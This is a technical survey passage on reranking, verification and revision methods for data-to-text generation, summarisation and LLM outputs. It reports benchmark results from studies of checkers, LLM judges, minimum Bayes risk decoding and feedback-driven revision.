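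Real scores can be reliable on one task and misleading on another. Iyengar tested a score that combines several weak checkers. On the mathematics set MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates, while answers selected by language model judges were right about 81% of the time. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, while a single call to a judge achieved 46–49%.

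Asking several judges does not necessarily remove false acceptances either. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language model judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and changed final accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same change raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

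The best threshold also depends on the number of candidates. For software repairs, requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the success rate with one candidate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct repairs and there was no other candidate to replace them. A lenient threshold worked best with two candidates, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

### Checking only part of a candidate

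A checker may be able to verify some claims in a candidate but not the whole text. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for questions about medical images. The method splits the candidates into separate claims, such as the body region or the main finding, and uses its limited checking on the claims most likely to change which candidate is chosen. One check can support some candidates and count against others.

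In theory, this can save many checks. If 64 candidates contain every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six checks, one per claim, identify the correct candidate. Checking whole candidates one by one takes about 60 checks to find it more than 95% of the time. Data-to-text systems cannot share checks between candidates so easily, because the input already gives the facts and the classifier must check whether each differently worded text expresses them.

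The method improved accuracy only slightly over a majority vote. In tests on four datasets of 2,000 to 10,000 questions each, with 16 candidates per question, the gain was 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points, and on two of the datasets it could easily be due to chance. Many checks of single claims were barely better than guessing. On the hardest dataset, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 questions, and for 706 of these, none of the 16 candidates was correct.

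*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) finds a similar limit for questions about videos. When a majority vote was already about as accurate as always picking the best candidate, adding a checker did not help and sometimes made the results significantly worse. Letting the generator zoom in or retrieve more frames did not improve the best available candidates. In some cases, having the checker model answer the question itself was more accurate and cheaper.

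More candidates are most clearly useful when an exact but resource-intensive check is available. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) uses a score that takes few resources to compute, but only to decide which candidates to check first. The method generates a few candidates, checks the highest-ranked ones exactly, and moves on to larger batches until a candidate passes. False acceptances don't put a floor on the error rate, because the score never makes the final decision.

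The most efficient fixed plan that always found a correct answer used 2.9 times as many resources as the adaptive method on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as many on programming tasks. This comparison included only problems for which at least one sampled candidate was correct. A fixed plan has to generate enough candidates for the hardest problem every time, while the adaptive method can stop early on easy ones. For data-to-text generation, a human proofreader could do the exact check, starting with the candidate the classifier ranks highest.

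## Reranking the output of large language models and open-ended text

The generators in most of these experiments were small and often left out facts. Current language models rarely do this with short inputs, so a reranker has less to correct. They still make many mistakes when the input is long or the text requires calculation.

### How often current models misstate data

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight language models on describing sets of one to nine triples. The triples came from questions about Czech and Slovak topics, and in some inputs names and dates were replaced with wrong or invented ones. Each model wrote 11,388 texts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another language model, Kimi K3, rated each text's faithfulness to the input from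 1 to 5 and labelled the errors.

The average rating ranged from 3.49 for Qwen3 1.7B to 4.96 for gpt-oss-120b. For the two largest models, each of the six error types, which include omissions, invented information and reversed relations, occurred in at most 1.3% of texts. Together, the six rates imply that at most about 4% of their texts were faulty. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Kimi K3 judged a sample of 648 texts more leniently than people did. For the three smallest models, 7–10% of texts lacked a fact and 4–13% contained invented information. Much of their poor performance was in Upper Sorbian, where their ratings averaged 1.43, compared with 4.70 in English.

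A few errors occurred because the input contradicted what the model had learned in training. When an input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, which still counts as a wrong value.

Longer inputs cause more errors. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, tested models on QUINTD-1, a benchmark with five kinds of data. GPT-5.1 counted the passages that were incorrect, misleading, impossible to check or otherwise faulty, but not omissions. These are the average numbers of errors per text:

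| Data | Input length in tokens | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B trained on WebNLG | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts | 122 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Ice hockey games | 335 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| Phone specifications | 1,280 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 1.22 |
| Weather forecasts | 3,294 | 0.76 | 2.53 | 1.86 | 6.10 |
| Health charts | 3,742 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 2.11 |

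GPT-4.1 averaged 1.05 errors per phone description. If errors occurred independently, about 65% of the descriptions would have at least one. For Wikidata facts, the share would be about 11%. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kasner and Dušek in which 76–86% of texts from models with 7 billion parameters contained an error on the same benchmark.

Better training again substantially reduced errors without any reranking. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters, trained on texts written by the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on everything except weather forecasts.

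Statements that require counting are another weak point. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026), Eida, Anand and colleagues had four models write statements such as "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired" about tables with 15 rows. Each model also wrote a short Python program to test each statement against the table. By this test, 48.7% of the statements from Llama 3.1 8B were true, 71.3% from Llama 3.1 70B, 87.3% from gpt-oss-20b and 93.8% from gpt-oss-120b. People agreed with the programs' results on 91.2% of a sample. Most disagreements were over true statements that a program had rejected, so the real shares are probably a little higher.

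GPT-4.1, the only commercial generator in these three studies, dates from 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 may well make fewer mistakes.

### Checking claims without a slot list

Because a news summary has no list of slots to check, a program must split the text into claims, compare each claim with the source, and combine the results into one score.

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with five facts about Marie Curie and a faulty text. The text begins "Marie Curie was born in Krakow in 1867" and then mentions her move to Paris, her research on radioactivity, and her discovery of radium with her husband Pierre. Their classifier gives these verdicts:

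| Claim | Input | Text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Warsaw | Krakow | incorrect |
| Birth year | 1867 | 1867 | correct |
| Field | radioactivity | radioactivity | correct |
| Discovery | radium | radium | correct |
| Year of death | 1934 | – | omitted |
| Moved to | – | Paris | extra |
| Husband | – | Pierre Curie | extra |

Here, precision covers the claims in the text and recall covers the facts in the input:

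precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra) = 3/6 = 0.50

recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted) = 3/5 = 0.60

This gives an F1 of 0.55.

The choice of score can change which candidate the reranker picks. Suppose one candidate corrects the birthplace to Warsaw but is otherwise the same. Its precision is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.73. Another candidate keeps Krakow but drops Paris and Pierre, which gives a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.67. A reranker that uses F1 picks the first candidate, but one that uses precision picks the second, which has the wrong birthplace. Summaries are supposed to leave things out, so checkers for them often measure only whether the source supports each claim. This can favour a short text with little information.

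Extra claims are the hardest to identify, because the classifier has to find them in the text and can't copy them from the input. On synthetic WebNLG errors, the best fine-tuned model had F1 scores of about 97% for omitted and incorrect facts but 81% for extra ones.

### Reranking texts from logical forms

A logical form expresses a question or statement as a formula that a program can process. For example, answer(density_1(m0)) represents a question about the population density of the place m0. In *Reranking for Natural Language Generation from Logical Forms* (2023), Haroutunian, Li and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, to turn such formulas into English questions. They gave it 15 examples and sampled until they had eight different candidates. For the density formula, "what is the population density of m0" is correct, but "how many people are in m0" is wrong because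 it refers to total population.

To train a reranker, the researchers needed a measure of which candidates were better. One annotator judged eight candidates for each of 200 logical forms on both content and fluency. BLEU's favourite candidate was correct in 66.7% of cases. A combination of three other measures did best, with 81.4%:

- BLEURT predicts how people would rate the candidate compared with a human reference.
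- PRISM measures how probable the candidate is as a paraphrase of the reference.
- A semantic parser gives the probability of recovering the original logical form from the candidate.

The reranker was CodeBERT, a model with about 110 million parameters. It learned to predict how the combined measure ranks the candidates, using only the logical form and the candidates themselves. The table shows the scores of Codex's most probable candidate and of the reranker's choice. The scores in brackets are for an oracle that chose candidates using the combined measure itself.

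| Dataset | Parser | BLEURT | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 93.0 → 93.5 (95.0) | 61.3 → 62.7 (70.7) | 3.7 → 4.4 (6.9) |
| GeoQuery | 81.8 → 90.9 (93.6) | 77.8 → 81.0 (86.0) | 28.1 → 32.5 (40.3) |
| CFQ | 49.0 → 61.9 (64.3) | 64.6 → 66.3 (71.5) | 15.8 → 17.2 (22.2) |

On CFQ, a large set of artificial questions, the reranker achieved 84% of the oracle's gain in parser probability but only 25% of the oracle's gain in BLEURT. This suggests that it improved fidelity more than fluency, although BLEURT and PRISM reflect both. The reranker was also trained to predict the same measures used to evaluate it, which probably inflates all the gains.

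Longer candidate lists helped only up to a point. Rerankers trained on lists of up to 16 candidates chose texts with lower BLEURT and PRISM scores from 32 candidates than from 16. A reranker trained on lists of 32 kept improving, so a reranker should probably be trained on lists as long as the lists it will rerank.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to pick the best candidate, but it did worse than CodeBERT. In about 14% of cases, it returned a text that was not one of the candidates.

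### Reranking summaries and translations

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tested entailment models as rerankers for news summaries. They found errors in about a quarter of the summaries from two of the best systems of the time. Their score compares every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the article:

score = average over summary sentences of the highest P(summary sentence follows from article sentence)

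The maximum makes sense because one supporting sentence is enough. But averaging can hide an error. If four sentences of a summary have a probability of 0.99 and the fifth has 0.10, the average is 0.81, so the summary ranks above one whose five sentences all have 0.80.

The researchers first tested reranking on 107 articles, each with both correct and incorrect summaries among its five candidates. Beam search ranked an incorrect summary first for 42.1% of the articles. Reranking with the language model BERT reduced this to 28.0%, while two weaker entailment models increased it. The researchers then used another entailment model, ESIM, to choose among 100 candidates for each of 100 new articles. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. This difference could easily be due to chance, but ESIM did not repeat the small improvement it had achieved with five candidates.

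Words shared between an article and its summary misled the entailment models. One article described a house that had been built for a former Australian prime minister and was now open for inspection. All five models gave an entailment probability of at least 96% to a summary beginning "the home was built for inspection".

In *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, Barrantes, Herudek and Wang (2020) found that entailment models ranked summaries significantly more accurately after training on examples that people had written to fool earlier models. Newer checkers such as FENICE and FIZZ also split the summary into short claims before checking it.

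In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization Using Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) used these checkers to choose among 16 candidate summaries. They also tried choosing the candidate that agreed best with 64 further summaries from the same model, and combining the two methods with 75% of the weight on agreement. The table shows averages for three summarization models on CNN/DailyMail news articles. FIZZ measures how well the article supports the summary.

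| Choice | ROUGE-L, sampling | FIZZ, sampling | ROUGE-L, diverse beam | FIZZ, diverse beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 33.38 | 39.36 | 31.64 | 68.44 |
| FENICE | 34.06 | 55.83 | 30.67 | 68.89 |
| Agreement | 33.87 | 47.26 | 31.14 | 60.60 |
| Mixture with FENICE | 34.11 | 52.44 | 31.23 | 65.85 |

With random sampling, all three methods raised both scores. With diverse beam search, FENICE barely raised the FIZZ score and lowered ROUGE-L by about one point. The trade-off was much larger on XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries, where reranking the beam with FENICE raised FIZZ from 25.05 to 33.23 but lowered ROUGE-L from 34.64 to 30.04. Part of this loss may be due to the human references, whose quality other researchers have criticized. The FIZZ gains may also overstate the improvement, because FENICE and FIZZ work similarly.

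Reranking changed human ratings very little. Crowd workers rated summaries of 50 articles, with candidates generated by diverse beam search. On a five-point scale, the mixture with FENICE scored 4.87 for factuality and 4.73 for fluency, compared with 4.79 and 4.71 without reranking. The human-written summaries scored 4.57 and 3.87. The automatic scores improved most clearly with sampled candidates, which the crowd workers did not rate.

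In translation, rerankers use trained quality metrics or agreement between candidates more often than entailment. Doing so risks the metric interference that Pombal and colleagues describe. Soetedjo and colleagues looked for similar side effects in summarisation and found that their agreement measure slightly favoured longer summaries.

### Language models as judges

A language model that judges candidates directly, with a rating or a list of errors, needs no extra training data, but its accuracy depends heavily on the model. Kochelka and colleagues adjusted their instructions on 540 texts that they had rated themselves, then tested several judges on another 108:

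| Judge | Same rating, 540 texts | Within one point, 540 texts | Same rating, 108 new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.6% | 89.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 66.7% | 88.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% | 88.3% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.8% | 80.9% | 48.1% |

Even the best judges disagreed with people on about three texts in ten, usually by one point. That is accurate enough for comparing models over thousands of texts, but less adequate for choosing between two good candidates. Many candidates from the largest generators would also tie at the top rating, since these generators average more than 4.9 out of 5.

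Weaker LLM judges tend to report too many errors. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues tested several on the crowd-labelled E2E outputs. Of the texts crowd workers considered correct, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 46.0%, Qwen3-32B 21.6% and Gemma 3 27B none, while Dušek and Kasner's 2020 entailment method accepted 86.4%. GPT-5.1 did much better in other tests. On a noisy collection of machine-written texts, it found individual errors with an F1 of 68.1%, close to the 68.9% of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model.

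Having the judge write a program makes its reasoning easier to inspect, but the program can be wrong too. Eida and colleagues found programs that treated "most" as "all", and others that reported no violations but labelled the statement false. Agreement with people ranged from 79.7% for Llama 3.1 8B's programs to 97.5% for gpt-oss-120b's.

### Generating facts and verifying them

Using a language model to check its own candidates makes sense only if it can recognise its own errors. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured this for facts that models had to recall from training, such as the final scores of basketball games. For games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of the correct scores proposed to it and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. The researchers call this difference between producing and checking answers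 the generation-verification gap.

Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If they ask the model about each score separately, it accepts only the correct one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, both about 10% of the time, and neither about 18%.

If the model were equally good at judging its own answers, it could use this ability to rerank them. Half of its answers are correct, so 40% of all answers would be correct and accepted, and 6% would be wrong and accepted. About 13% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 50% without the check. The actual result could be worse because the model may be more likely to accept its own mistakes than mistakes in scores proposed by someone else.

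The gap was widest for facts that appear often enough in the training data for the model to recognise but not recall. GPT-5.4 was good at both tasks for recent games and at neither for most lottery numbers. Making models reason for longer did not close the gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and wrong statements. Smaller versions of the models lost more of their ability to reject wrong statements than of their ability to accept correct ones, so a small checker is especially likely to accept wrong statements.

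These results may not carry over to data-to-text generation, where the input contains the facts and the model does not need to remember them. A model can even be better at writing texts than at checking them. Qwen3-32B wrote fairly accurate descriptions of Wikidata facts, with 0.45 errors per text, but as a judge it rejected most of the correct E2E texts. The tasks and instructions differed, but developers should still test a model's ability to check texts separately from its ability to write them.

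### Choosing the candidate that agrees most with the others

Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the candidate that is most similar to the others on average, so it needs no checker that reads the source. It assumes that correct texts resemble each other, while errors differ from text to text. It fails when most candidates make the same mistake. Suppose three of five candidates for the Cotto input omit the coffee shop and the other two state all three slots. Let the similarity of two texts be the number of facts they share, divided by the number of facts that appear in either. An incomplete text has a similarity of 1 to the other two incomplete texts and 2/3 to the two complete ones, for an average of 0.83. A complete text averages 0.75, so the system picks an incomplete one.

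In *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026) used several models to try to reduce shared mistakes. Their similarity measure combines ROUGE-L with a comparison of vectors that represent the two texts' meanings. In the table, each method except greedy decoding used eight answers from two models. "Model's choice" means a language model picked the most consistent answer. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and LegalBench tests legal reasoning.

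| Method | TruthfulQA, true and informative | LegalBench, interpretation accuracy | LegalBench, rule application F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 69.5% | 35.1% | 42.9% |
| Model's choice | 76.5% | 39.2% | 45.5% |
| Highest agreement | 80.3% | 54.2% | 50.8% |
| Oracle | 81.5% | 69.7% | 53.9% |

Agreement came close to the oracle on TruthfulQA but fell well short of it on legal interpretation. The TruthfulQA oracle chose the answer whose characters best matched a reference, so it may have missed some correct answers with different wording.

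More samples from the same model add less than their number suggests. If K models each write M texts, and the errors of texts from the same model have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of texts is

effective number = K × M / (1 + (M − 1) × ρ)

With four models, four texts from each and a correlation of 0.5, the 16 texts are equivalent to 6.4 independent ones. Even with unlimited texts per model, the number can't exceed K/ρ, which is 8 here. The formula also assumes that different models make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for common misconceptions.

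Meta uses the method with 16 texts per request to draft interpretations of regulations. In a blind comparison, legal experts preferred its drafts to those written by people in 30 of 37 cases. But the experts saw only isolated passages, which put human drafts at a disadvantage if they defined their terms elsewhere. The reviewers also found references without a citation in 25.2% of the system's drafts, compared with 12.4% of the human ones.

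The similarity measure has to recognise paraphrases. Haroutunian and colleagues tried choosing the text that Codex produced most often, word for word. This was less accurate than choosing the most probable text, presumably because correct answers with different wording were counted separately.

Agreement can also require many comparisons. Soetedjo and colleagues compared 16 candidates with 64 additional summaries, which took 1,024 comparisons per article, while FENICE had to check only 16 summaries. FENICE alone also achieved higher FIZZ scores than agreement alone. Checking against a source therefore seems the better first choice when one is available, and agreement is more useful for questions without one.

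### Returning errors for revision

A system can also tell a language model which errors the checker found and ask it to rewrite the text. Unlike reranking, this can produce a correct text even if every candidate was wrong. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues tested it on WebNLG with up to three rounds of revision. Their classifier listed omitted, extra and incorrect facts for the reviser. For comparison, they had the reviser itself criticize the text.

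| Feedback | BLEU, Gemma 3 4B | METEOR, Gemma 3 4B | BLEU, Llama 3.1 8B | METEOR, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 53.81 | 41.58 | 53.81 | 41.58 |
| Own criticism, one round | 51.99 | 40.98 | 48.51 | 39.86 |
| Own criticism, three rounds | 51.54 | 40.82 | 47.26 | 39.72 |
| Classifier, one round | 53.73 | 41.80 | 53.93 | 41.82 |
| Classifier, three rounds | 53.69 | 41.85 | 53.88 | 41.86 |

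Self-criticism lowered the scores, and more rounds lowered them further. The classifier's feedback left BLEU almost unchanged and raised METEOR slightly, which would be consistent with it restoring a few missing facts. The original generator was already strong on WebNLG, so there was little to correct.

The effect on facts is clearer in the opposite task, extracting triples from a text, because the score is based directly on the number of correct triples. After three rounds with the classifier's feedback, Qwen3-14B raised the F1 score of one extraction system from 67.5% to 74.1%. When Qwen3-14B used its own criticism instead, the score fell to 58.7%. Triples are easier to correct than text because the model can add, delete or replace one without changing the others.

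The costs differ in kind as well as in size. For 16 candidates or three rounds of revision, the methods need:

| Method | Texts to generate | Comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking against the source | 16 | 16 with the source | all texts in parallel |
| Agreement | 16 | 120 between candidates | all texts in parallel |
| Revision | 1 draft and up to 3 revisions | up to 3 with the source | one step after another |

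Revision usually requires generating the fewest texts, and it can stop as soon as the checker finds no errors. However, the user has to wait for each revision in turn, while a system with enough hardware can generate 16 candidates in parallel in about the time it takes to generate one.

False alarms are also more dangerous in revision than in reranking. A reranker that wrongly rejects a correct text may still pick another correct one, but a reviser may change a correct fact to pass the check. If 4% of a generator's texts were faulty, and the checker flagged all of them along with 10% of the correct texts, the system would revise 40 faulty texts and 96 correct ones out of every 1,000.
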